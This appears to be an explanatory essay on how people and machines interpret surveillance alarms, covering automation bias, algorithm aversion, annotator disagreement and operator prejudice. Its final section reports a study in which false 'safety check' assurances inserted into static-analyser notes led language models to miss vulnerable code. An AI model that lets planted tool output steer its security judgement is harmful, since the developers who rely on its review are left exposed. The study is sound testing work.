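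By Bayes' rule, a missing mark can even be more informative than a mark. Suppose that a program leaves 8% of cancers and 20% of normal cases unmarked, which is close to its record in the trial. A mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by 92 ÷ 80 = 1.15, which barely changes them, while the absence of a mark multiplies them by 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. A reader who had learned to give marks little weight and to be reassured by their absence would be responding sensibly to such a program.

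But how much she may relax depends on the false-alarm rate. If the program left 90% of normal cases unmarked instead of 20%, the absence of a mark would multiply the odds by about 0.09. An absent mark is reassuring only when the program marks few healthy people. Practising radiologists seem to overlook this. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* (2022), they took a program's false-alarm rate into account when it classed a mammogram as positive, but not when it classed one as negative.

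### The man at the barrier

A station supervisor who opens an alert about the man at the ticket barrier could face all these influences at once. The words "suspicious behaviour" may lower the amount of evidence she needs and lead her to look for furtive glances and a hand in a pocket, which almost anyone will show within six minutes. A score of 0.71 would give her an anchor. A frame around him would draw her eye away from the stairs, where his sister is hurrying towards him. The dozens of people without a frame would look a little more innocent than before.

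The argument so far extrapolates from evidence about faces and scans. There is little direct evidence on how an algorithm's label affects the reading of conduct. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* (2018), a study of police work, describes an officer who classed a young boy as a pickpocket based on what her screen displayed. It argues that a "suspect" label in a police system tends to "solidify" suspicion, though it grants that officers do doubt such systems. The example resembles the situation in a station, but nobody knows what the officer would have thought of the boy without the screen.

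Researchers could test whether an alarm changes how people interpret ambiguous behaviour by adapting the method in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (2013). In that study, people watched street videos and pushed a joystick forward as the behaviour grew more suspicious. The study included no algorithmic alarms, but an experimenter could show one to half the viewers and compare the joystick traces. There is already good reason to expect that people's interpretations of behaviour can change. In *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (2019), viewers judged the same incident to be less intentional in body camera footage than in dashboard camera footage, partly because the body camera showed less of the person wearing it.

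An experiment of this kind could show how much more often people say "suspicious" after an alarm, but it would be much harder to show whether they are right. Two photographs either show the same man or they don't, and a biopsy can show what a shadow was, but calculating d′ for suspicion requires knowing what each person in the video intended.

A label could affect judgments of conduct more than judgments of faces. The ideal criterion shift is the logarithm of the label's likelihood ratio, divided by d′, so it grows as d′ shrinks. When a picture gives no information about the question, even a perfect reasoner can use only the label and the base rate. A few frames of a man standing still, with his face blurred, give almost no information. The supervisor will feel that she is judging the picture, but her judgment will depend mostly on the label.

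If the label affected her judgement as much as it affected that of the officer in the first example, she would suspect 31% of the harmless people it flagged instead of 20%, and 81% of the offenders instead of 70%. At a station where one person in 10,000 is planning an offence, the alarm would flag about 1,600 harmless people for every offender, even on a generous estimate of its value. Both percentages rise by 11 points, so for each additional offender she suspected because of the label, she would also suspect about 1,600 additional harmless people.

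## Why a machine's label seems objective

A supervisor who suspects the man at the barrier mainly because of a label may feel no need to defend her suspicion, since the label came from a computer and computers are supposed to be objective. A judgement can be objective in at least three senses: nobody used personal discretion in making it, the same case always gets the same answer, or it is true.

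Judgments are often free of discretion, consistent or correct without being all three. Deciding by coin toss involves no discretion, but it can produce different answers to the same question. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is consistent and involves no discretion, but its readings are wrong. A doctor who correctly diagnoses a rare disease on a hunch has used a great deal of discretion.

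### Machines and numbers as a cure for opinion

The hope that a procedure could remove opinion is older than computers. In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe how nineteenth-century makers of scientific atlases came to distrust their own eyes. Earlier illustrators had drawn ideal specimens and left out what they took for accidental flaws. From about mid-century, many scientists preferred photographs and tracing instruments, which they expected to record nature without interference. Daston and Galison call this ideal "mechanical objectivity". The British physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as symmetrical figures. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he realised that real splashes were irregular and that he had been dismissing the untidy ones as exceptions.

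Worthington's photographs corrected a real error. But scientists also used photographs that showed less than a good drawing would have, because they cared more about avoiding human interference than about detail. Someone still had to interpret the photographs. In the twentieth century, scientists who compiled atlases of X-rays and brain recordings openly relied on trained judgement to tell normal from abnormal.

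Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that impersonal procedures appeal to officials whom others distrust. These officials have to show that they followed a rule because they cannot ask the public to trust their judgement, as officials with secure authority can. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of Porter's main examples, developed elaborate cost-benefit calculations to justify its dams and canals to Congress and to powerful opponents. Quantification, he writes, is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A security guard has far less authority than an army engineer. If a parent asks why she stopped a boy, saying that the system flagged him may settle the matter more easily than saying that he looked wrong to her.

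### From "not my opinion" to "a fact"

People rarely spell out why a program's label should count as objective. The reasoning seems to go roughly like this:

1. The program treats like inputs alike.
2. So its label does not depend on this operator's opinion.
3. So it depends on nobody's opinion.
4. So it is a fact about the scene.

It is nearly true that a program treats like cases alike, since the same version will normally give the same footage the same score. But cases count as alike only if the program computes similar numbers for them. Two men who wait in exactly the same way may get different scores because the sun is shining on one of them.

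The label also does not depend on the operator. The waiting man scores 0.71 whether the supervisor is cheerful or has just argued with a passenger. This is a real advantage, because *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* cites earlier work showing that people's moods affect how suspicious they find the same kind of footage.

The argument wrongly concludes that because a label isn't the operator's opinion, it is nobody's. A machine that marks multiple-choice exams treats every candidate alike, whatever the invigilator thinks, but whoever wrote the answer key decided which answers count as correct. Behaviour software likewise depends on the views of the people who choose its categories, collect and label its examples, set its threshold and decide where to put the cameras.

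A label could be wrong even if no human opinion went into it, just as a bathroom scale can be wrong. A label can also be true when people chose its definition. For example, someone at a railway company decides where "the track" begins, but a supervisor can still confirm by looking that a person is lying on it. She has no similar way to check a label that interprets what someone is doing, such as "suspicious behaviour", so the origins of that label matter more.

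### Who decides what suspicious behaviour looks like

Developers train anomaly-detection programs on examples, and many researchers use a public collection of videos called UCF-Crime. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018), the paper that introduced it, lists 13 kinds of "anomaly", including burglary, shoplifting, fighting and vandalism. Loitering is not on that list, but it is a category in the collection described in *Anomaly Detection in Video Sequences* (2021). Whether a program can learn to treat loitering as abnormal therefore depends partly on which collection its developers use.

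Ten trained annotators gathered the videos for the UCF-Crime dataset, which excludes any in which the anomaly was not clear. This left 950 videos of anomalies and 950 normal ones. Excluding doubtful cases is sensible if the aim is a clean set of examples, but operators most need help with those cases.

Annotators often see very little of each scene. *Suspicious Behavior* (Kronman and Zingerle, 2022) describes an artwork in the form of a training course for annotators, in which the visitor gets ten seconds to say whether a clip contains suspicious behaviour. The clips come from VIRAT, a real collection whose makers had cut the footage into ten-second segments for online workers to label. A ten-second clip of the man at the barrier would show a man standing still. The artists also point out that when several workers label each video, the organisers may keep only the videos on which they agree.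 A worker who wants to be paid then has reason to guess what the others will say.

Other projects keep the disputed cases but leave the disagreement out of the labels. For the collection with the loitering category, annotators marked each frame 1 for abnormal or 0 for normal. The researchers averaged the marks and applied a threshold of 0.5. If six annotators in ten call a frame abnormal, the program receives the same label as if all ten had. A video then counts as an anomaly if any of its frames does.

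A more recent system produces a number instead of a category. For *Transformer-Driven Multimodal Fusion for Explainable Suspiciousness Estimation in Visual Surveillance*, Yadav and Kumar (2025) built a collection of 65,500 still images and a program that gives each scene a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1. The program combines counts of people, weapons, fires, "suspicious" facial expressions and cases of "abnormal" body language. Weapons influenced the score most (34.2%), followed by body language (28.5%).

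Two experts labelled the images for body language and suspiciousness, and a senior annotator settled the doubtful cases. A score of 0.71 from this program is therefore best understood as a prediction of the number those people would have given the picture. Yadav and Kumar also call it a risk score, but the labels do not record whether anyone in the pictures went on to do harm. An operator who sees two decimal places could easily mistake the score for a measurement of danger.

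### When other people label the same videos

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, tested how much such labels depend on the annotator. They asked new annotators to sort the 950 anomaly videos in UCF-Crime into the 13 categories or a fourteenth, "normal", without telling them that every video came from the abnormal half of the dataset. The annotators labelled at least 30% of the videos of stealing, shoplifting and burglary as normal.

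In one of these videos, a person puts clothes into a bag and walks out of the picture. It could be theft, or the person could have paid at a till off camera. In another, someone takes boxes from a doorway and may or may not own them. Liu and colleagues accept that these videos show crimes but argue that nobody could know it from the footage alone. The original labels may therefore be correct, yet a program trained on them may still learn the wrong thing, because it has to connect the word "shoplifting" with something visible and the footage does not show what made the act shoplifting.

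A separate group of annotators marked when the abnormal events in three video collections began and ended, knowing that each video contained at least one. Liu and colleagues measured the annotators' agreement with kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall values ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, and the lowest value for any two annotators was 0.38. If those two had each marked half the frames as abnormal, they would have agreed on about 69% of them. If each frame has a right answer, one of them was wrong wherever they disagreed, so they could not have averaged more than about 85% correct.

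Disagreement thus limits how accurate a group of annotators can be, but two people who agree on every frame may still be wrong about all of them. This matters because software alone can increase agreement. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people label ten surveillance videos each. For half the videos, a program had already marked out segments and labelled each one "normal" or "abnormal", and the annotators could change both the segments and the labels.

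With the program's suggestions, annotators worked 23% faster and agreed with each other more. The variety of their labels hardly changed overall, so most of the extra agreement was probably about when events started and stopped. The researchers do not rule out a subtler influence on what people called normal. They had no independent answers to compare the labels with, so nobody can say whether the labels became more accurate. If developers train a new program on labels made this way, the apparent human consensus will partly reflect the old program's suggestions.

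### A program that learned the place

Liu and colleagues also showed how a program can be consistent and badly wrong. They used a collection filmed at 13 places and arranged the training videos so that each place appeared with only normal behaviour or only abnormal behaviour. They then tested the trained program in two ways:

| Test videos | Chance of ranking an abnormal frame above a normal one | False-alarm rate |
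|---|---|---|
| Places the program had not seen | 94.6% | 0.4% |
| The training places, with normal and abnormal behaviour swapped | 16.4% | 44.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the middle column, so a result of 16.4% means that the program usually got the answer backwards. It had evidently learned to associate certain places with trouble, and it treated them as suspicious even when the people there were doing nothing unusual.

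The researchers designed this split to expose the fault, and most real training sets are less extreme. But the researchers also made artificial videos of ordinary events in places where UCF-Crime and another collection show crimes and accidents, and existing programs raised many false alarms on these videos. A program with this fault would treat everyone at a given ticket barrier alike, and no operator's prejudice would affect its scores, but the supervisor would still see a label based on the barrier rather than the man.

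### Operators have opinions too

Unaided operators may do no better. In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong describe shadowing 25 operators for 592 hours in three British control rooms in 1995 and 1996. They recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", in which an operator watched someone for more than a minute or at the request of someone outside the control room, such as the police. Of the main targets, 93% were male and 39% were teenagers. Black people were targeted 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the local population would suggest.

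These figures alone do not prove prejudice, since the targets might have been behaving differently from other people. Norris and Armstrong therefore noted the reason for each surveillance. The largest group, 36%, was for "no obvious reason", meaning that the person was not a known offender and had done nothing to suggest crime or disorder. This proportion varied greatly depending on who was being watched.

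| Person watched | Share watched for "no obvious reason" |
|---|---|
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

Operators at all three sites believed they could recognise troublemakers by their walk. The signs they gave included both "head up, back straight" and "chin down, head down, shuffling along". In one incident, two operators saw a young black man with a bag say goodbye to a friend with a handshake, which they took for a drug deal. They followed him to a clothes shop, which turned out to be his workplace, and trained a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods.

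The surveillances led to 45 police deployments, 12 of which led to arrests, or about one for every 74 surveillances. Black people made up 32% of the targets but only 9% of those arrested. That difference is not strong evidence that operators suspected the wrong people, because the 9% is a single person, according to Statewatch's review of the researchers' book. The review adds that some of the arrests, for breach of the peace, resulted only from the police approaching people. Arrests are therefore a poor measure of how often the operators were right.

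At one site, prejudice was also part of the operators' instructions. A police officer told them to give priority to black youths, so they concentrated on a junction with a row of bus stops and hardly watched most of the other cameras. If the site had installed behaviour software only on the cameras at that junction, its alerts would still have fallen mainly on the people the officer had chosen, even if the program applied the same criteria to everyone on camera.

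### Trained eyes and consistent ratings

In the joystick study mentioned earlier, *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, 11 trained operators from Manchester's control room and 33 students rated the same 40 clips of the city's streets. The two groups found the clips about equally suspicious on average. The operators tended to look at the same parts of the picture as each other, and the study reports that their ratings were also more consistent than the students'.

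The evidence about the ratings is weak. The study compares the range of ratings in each group, 2.31 for the operators and 2.77 for the students. If "range" means the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, 33 people would normally show a wider range than 11 even if both groups were equally consistent. The finding about where people looked does not have this problem, because it ignores the extremes. But the operators worked in one control room and knew the streets in the clips, so they may have shared local habits as much as skill.

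Neither result shows that the operators were right. The researchers say that no objectively correct rating exists for such footage and that they did not try to set one. Yet University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, a press release about the study, describes the operators as more consistent "at spotting suspicious events", which implies that the events really were suspicious. This wording treats consistent judgments as true ones, as people also do with computers' output.

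*How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise*... (Marchment and Gill, 2023) reviewed 11 studies, with known right answers, of whether people can recognise someone who is planning or committing a malicious act. Accuracy was around chance, and experienced observers did not differ significantly from novices. Familiarity with a place and training in behaviour may help. A program that did only slightly better than guessing might still beat many of the people it assists.

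### What a machine could improve

In *Unblinking Eyes*, the philosopher Kevin Macnish compares surveillance by people, by computers, and by computers that filter footage for a person who makes the decisions. He warns against relying too heavily on Norris and Armstrong's figures, which come from 25 operators at three sites in the 1990s. Those operators all watched public cameras, although most British cameras were private, and operators may have become more professional since. But he accepts that someone with 50 screens has to choose where to look, and that these choices easily follow stereotypes.

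A computer can reduce an operator's need to choose whom to watch. It does not get bored, and it can flag a middle-aged shoplifter to an operator who watches only teenagers. Macnish quotes the philosopher Emrys Westacott, who argues that machines for catching speeding drivers are fairer than police officers because a driver's race, class or manner does not affect them. Speeding is a good example but a special case. The law defines the offence as a number, which a speed camera measures, but no law defines suspicious behaviour as a score above 0.70. Lawmakers also chose the speed limit in public, and drivers can read it on a sign.

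Macnish replies to Westacott that programmers can build prejudice into the code without meaning to. He describes software that recognises when people are together, so that it does not raise an alarm when someone leaves a bag with a friend. The software relies on how people move in crowds, which differs between cultures. For example, pedestrians average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada. If the developers used only Western crowds, the program might fail to recognise the companions of travellers from elsewhere and treat their bags as abandoned. Such a fault would affect everyone who passes the system, not only the people one prejudiced operator watches.

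A fault in software may be easier to correct than one in a workforce, because developers can change the code once and update every camera overnight. They can also rerun the same footage with one detail altered to see whether the score changes. Macnish prefers combining the computer with an operator, even though the operator may become complacent. He also warns that the program's bias may match the operator's own and so go unnoticed. An operator who already distrusts teenagers may get alerts about them from a program trained on footage that people like her selected. She will then think that an independent source agrees with her.

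### Impartial or accurate

People can believe that a program is impartial without believing that it is accurate, and vice versa. The inspector general found no bias in the alert at Kenwood High School, although the supposed weapon was a bag of crisps. A face recognition program could be right 99% of the time but make nearly all its mistakes on people from one ethnic group. Psychologists have studied both beliefs, though mostly outside control rooms.

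In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that participants were less likely to see bias in decisions that left women or ethnic minorities worse off when an algorithm had made the decision than when a person had. Participants believed that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who someone is, and so treats everyone equally. Members of the disadvantaged groups tended to think so too.

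The belief made people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination. This resembles treating a judgment as a fact because it seems to be nobody's opinion. If a seemingly impartial judge keeps rejecting women, people may conclude that something is wrong with the women. A supervisor whose software flags mostly teenagers could likewise conclude that teenagers are more suspicious, when the program may have learned to flag them from its examples.

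Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, found in seven studies that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans do. They trace this assumption to the beliefs that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional than humans. People may therefore infer impartiality from accuracy, although the two are different.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they did not think the algorithm had prejudiced motives. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. Some of this is reasonable, since intentions matter to blame and a program has no motives, but the rejected applicant loses the same job either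 way, and the company chose to use the program.

The findings are mixed. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the difference probably doesn't reflect rival camps of researchers. Given these findings, some operators may not regard a machine as neutral.

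### Whether people defer to machines as such

Operators could also follow a program because it seems to have authority. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study from Utrecht University, tested this with 977 students, graduates and professionals. They read summaries of research papers and decided which belonged in a review. An AI recommended the papers to some participants and advised others against them, while the rest had no AI. The summaries appeared with the name of a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or none.

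The AI's verdicts swayed decisions strongly in all three groups of participants. The journals' names had little effect, except that participants included more irrelevant papers when a prestigious name accompanied them. The comparison is not quite even, because the AI assessed exactly what participants had to decide, while a journal's prestige is almost no indication of whether a paper is relevant. The study also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so it can't show that people deferred to the AI because it was a machine.

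The face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues did include that comparison, and labels supposedly from a computer influenced people no more than labels supposedly from a human. Differences between people may matter more than whether a label comes from a machine or a human. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) found that trust in automation was a primary factor in whether people treated an AI as an authority, and that their moral attitudes affected how far they deferred to it on ethically sensitive questions.

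People do seem to expect machines to be more accurate than humans, at least at first. In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. When asked, the students rated automated aids above human ones. But when making decisions, they preferred to rely on themselves, and they were more likely to neglect a useful aid if it was a machine than if it was a person. Dzindolet's team suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice its mistakes and lose trust in it. The finding is an early example of what researchers now call algorithm aversion.

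## When operators distrust alarms or follow only those they agree with

Operators can also trust a machine too little. The students in Dzindolet's study neglected an aid that could have helped them find the soldier, and supervisors at Willesden Green never acknowledged a large minority of their alerts. Operators may disregard an alarm because earlier ones were false, because they dislike taking advice from a computer, or because they disagree with this one.

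### The cry-wolf effect

In the cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, false alarms can make people respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them. The effect is partly sensible, since an operator who expects the next alarm to be false may have learned the system's positive predictive value, the proportion of its alarms that are true.

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) and reliance (relaxing when it is silent) may be two separate kinds of trust. In principle, compliance should depend on how often the system raises false alarms, and reliance on how often it misses a threat. If a gun detector goes off at every bag of crisps but never misses a gun, a guard has good reason to doubt its alarms but can relax while it is silent. If another detector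 misses half of all guns but never raises a false alarm, she should act as soon as it sounds and keep watching when it doesn't.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others each heard one of three spoken alarms: one that was always right, one that gave 32 false alarms along with 40 correct ones, or one that missed 32 of the 40 failures. They knew which kind of mistake to expect.

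| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, as a share of all alarms | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Students agreed with a correct alarm | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with a false alarm | – | 35% | – |
| Students overlooked a failure the aid had missed | – | – | 5% |
| Time to respond after a correct alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms hurt performance the most. Students who heard them took almost twice as long to report a real failure as students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03. They still agreed with nearly all the correct alarms, so they were not ignoring the aid. They seem to have double-checked the gauge each time, which is reasonable when little more than half of the alarms are right.

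This aid never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they steered worse during those periods than students with the perfect aid, evidently because they kept looking at the gauge. False alarms had reduced both their reliance and their compliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

The students distrusted the alarm and were slower to believe it, but it evidently still influenced them. When nothing was wrong, they reported a failure in 8% of the trials without an alarm and in 35% of the trials with a false alarm. These percentages are rough because each group had only seven or eight students.

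Students whose aid missed most failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. In Skitka's flight task, where the aid missed six events in 100, students caught only 59% of the missed events, apparently because misses were too rare to keep them watching.

In the gauge task, each faulty aid made only one kind of mistake. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, used aids that made both. Sixty Israeli students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each image, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none. Students relaxed after a green cue when 95% of the red cues were correct. When only 75% were correct, they ignored the green cues, although 90% of those were right. The accuracy of the green cues had no such effect on how students responded to red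 ones.

Dixon and colleagues had suggested that false alarms do more harm than misses because people notice them more easily. But Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every trial whether they had been right, which made both errors equally visible, and false alarms still did more harm. They suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so go back to watching for themselves whenever they doubt the system.

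Compliance seems to be sturdier than reliance. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while alarms had to become much less accurate before compliance fell. Meyer's students adjusted partly to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. All of these participants were students in short sessions, and half the trials in the gauge and luggage tasks contained a real event. A guard who sees one real gun in several thousand alerts over a year may well become much less responsive than these students did.

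### Rejecting a machine that does better

Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own judgement to an algorithm's, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. Fear of an attack could explain the crew's mistake just as well as distrust of computers could.

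The students who searched for the digit 3 also gave their aid too little weight. Simply copying the more accurate cues would have given the right answer about 92% of the time. By their last block of trials, students with those cues had a d′ of 2.39, which corresponds to at most about 88% correct. Once students had some practice, the less accurate cues did not improve their performance, although they would have done better by copying even those.

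People who underuse a machine's advice are not necessarily averse to machines, because they may ignore good advice from anyone. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on algorithmic advice in organisations, reports that people often value a human's recommendation more highly than a machine's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this by giving people the same advice from both sources.

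The study's 605 Dutch participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the rest that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

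Only 11.5% of participants dismissed the teacher whom the algorithm scored lowest, and 11.9% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the scores came from consultants. Random choice would have picked that teacher a third of the time. About four in five participants instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence against automation bias, by which they mean following an algorithm more readily than a person. The experiment does show that these participants were no more likely to follow advice because it was labeled as an algorithm's. It provides little evidence about people who fail to look for other information, because the written evaluation was right beside the score. Skitka's stories about engines and gauges had the same limitation.

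### Following the advice that fits

Selective adherence means following automated advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in their second experiment by varying the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% followed the score against the teacher with the Dutch name and 12.3% followed it against El Amrani.

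The evidence is weaker than those averages suggest. The difference amounts to about a dozen people and is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which assumes the direction of the result in advance. The figures were 6.2% and 12.9% when the scores came from consultants, but 10.6% and 11.6% when they came from an algorithm. This contrast between consultants and the algorithm could be due to chance, but the experiment still gives little direct evidence that people adhere selectively to an algorithm.

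The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It ran in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor had helped select the families. The civil servants were less likely to act on the score if it came from an algorithm, and less likely to dismiss El Amrani than a teacher with a Dutch name. The scandal may have made them more careful about discrimination, or only about how they answered. Their profession may also have mattered, since the earlier participants were ordinary citizens.

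Court records offer some evidence from real decisions. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a computer's risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study of this change by Stevenson (2018), which found that judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar one for a black defendant. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. The records cannot rule out that judges knew something relevant that the score left out.

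Police officers may have better reasons for selective trust. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios each, involving a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects. Interviews with other officers had established which place matched professional judgement. For the cash machine robbery, it was the place near the motorway, because such robbers almost always escape that way in fast cars.

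Officers rated their trust in matching recommendations at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and in the others at about 4.9. The more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Adding a reason, such as "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway", made no significant difference.

Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Even the recommendations that contradicted professional judgement scored above the middle of the scale. The scenarios also had no correct answer, so the officers who preferred the motorway may have been right.

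An unbiased officer who applies Bayes' rule can end up following only the advice she agrees with. Say she is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and the program is right 70% of the time. If it recommends the other road, her confidence in the motorway should fall to 63%, and if it recommends the motorway, her confidence should rise to 90%. She should go to the motorway either way, as she would have done without the program. Selective adherence is a bias only if the prior belief deserves less weight than she gives it. The motorway is relevant to the robbers' escape, but a school board can't judge how someone teaches from their surname.

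### How a machine can support a prejudice

An operator who often overrules the software can still use it to justify a prejudice. Suppose the program at a station flags people at random, so its label "suspicious behaviour" carries no information. It flags 100 teenagers and 100 adults. A supervisor who distrusts teenagers stops 50 of the flagged teenagers and 10 of the flagged adults, and dismisses the other 140 alerts as mistakes.

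Five in six of the people she stops are teenagers, entirely because of her own choices. Yet she can truthfully tell each of them that the system flagged them, and tell her manager that she doesn't follow it blindly, since she overruled 70% of its alerts. If she remembers the 60 alerts she agreed with better than the 140 she dismissed, she may conclude that the software is good at spotting troublemakers.

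Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that an algorithm can "give permission" to act on a prejudice, because its advice seems neutral and the person feels less responsible. They therefore expected selective adherence to be stronger with an algorithm than with a human expert, but their data did not support this. However, they measured whom people dismissed, not how people justified it. The supervisor might have stopped the same teenagers on a colleague's tip, but the software would still give her an excuse that sounds less personal.

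Selective adherence also limits which errors human review can correct. Selten and colleagues point out that officers are unlikely to catch a program's error if they share the bias behind it, and that a program without that bias may fail to persuade them. In the benefits scandal, tax officials manually checked the applications the algorithm had flagged. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

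### Cadets, crowd workers and experts

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

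In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The denominators include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the public's switching may have been reasonable. But the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, whereas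 the public's rate was almost the same in both cases.

The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, meaning that someone received correct advice and did not switch. That figure is probably inflated, because the number of trials counted is close to the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice, including rounds in which it agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who recognised an aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms.

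The cadets are not yet serving officers. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but tested the cadets in 2025, when more people had experience of AI. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may be due to military training, the academy's selection of students, or the three-year gap. The experiment did not test omission errors.

In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, the kind of participant and the kind of task both seem to matter. Three of the studies that found automation bias tested experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence for it was much weaker than in the studies of online workers. Two others found it among people with medical knowledge, but on work unlike their own, such as labelling medical articles by topic. (The survey's breakdown adds up to ten studies with automation bias, although it counts nine.)

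Experts may resist wrong advice because they know more or because they care more about the answer. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because the online workers had neither the knowledge nor much reason to care. A realistic task also does not guarantee resistance, as the results with heart traces and mammograms showed.

### When a language model receives the alarm

Some alarms now go to a language model before a person sees them. In software security, a static analyser scans code for possible weaknesses, and a language model then judges its findings. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when those findings are wrong. The study paired short pieces of code that had a known vulnerability with repaired versions, and attached notes in the style of an analyser. Some notes gave a false assurance that the vulnerable code had a safety check, and others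 raised a false alarm that the repaired code lacked one. The code alone was enough to expose either error.

The model deepseek-chat flagged 75% of the vulnerable pieces when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. It correctly cleared 79% of the repaired pieces when given false alarms and only 67% when given true notes, the opposite of the expected effect. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added to check their first results. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's eleven model configurations.

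Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao explain this difference by saying that an alarm directs the model to a particular line, where it finds the check, while an assurance leads it to stop looking. When its only task was to verify the claims, deepseek-chat refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually detect the error if it looked. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms in the main test, though false assurances did mislead it on a later set of code.

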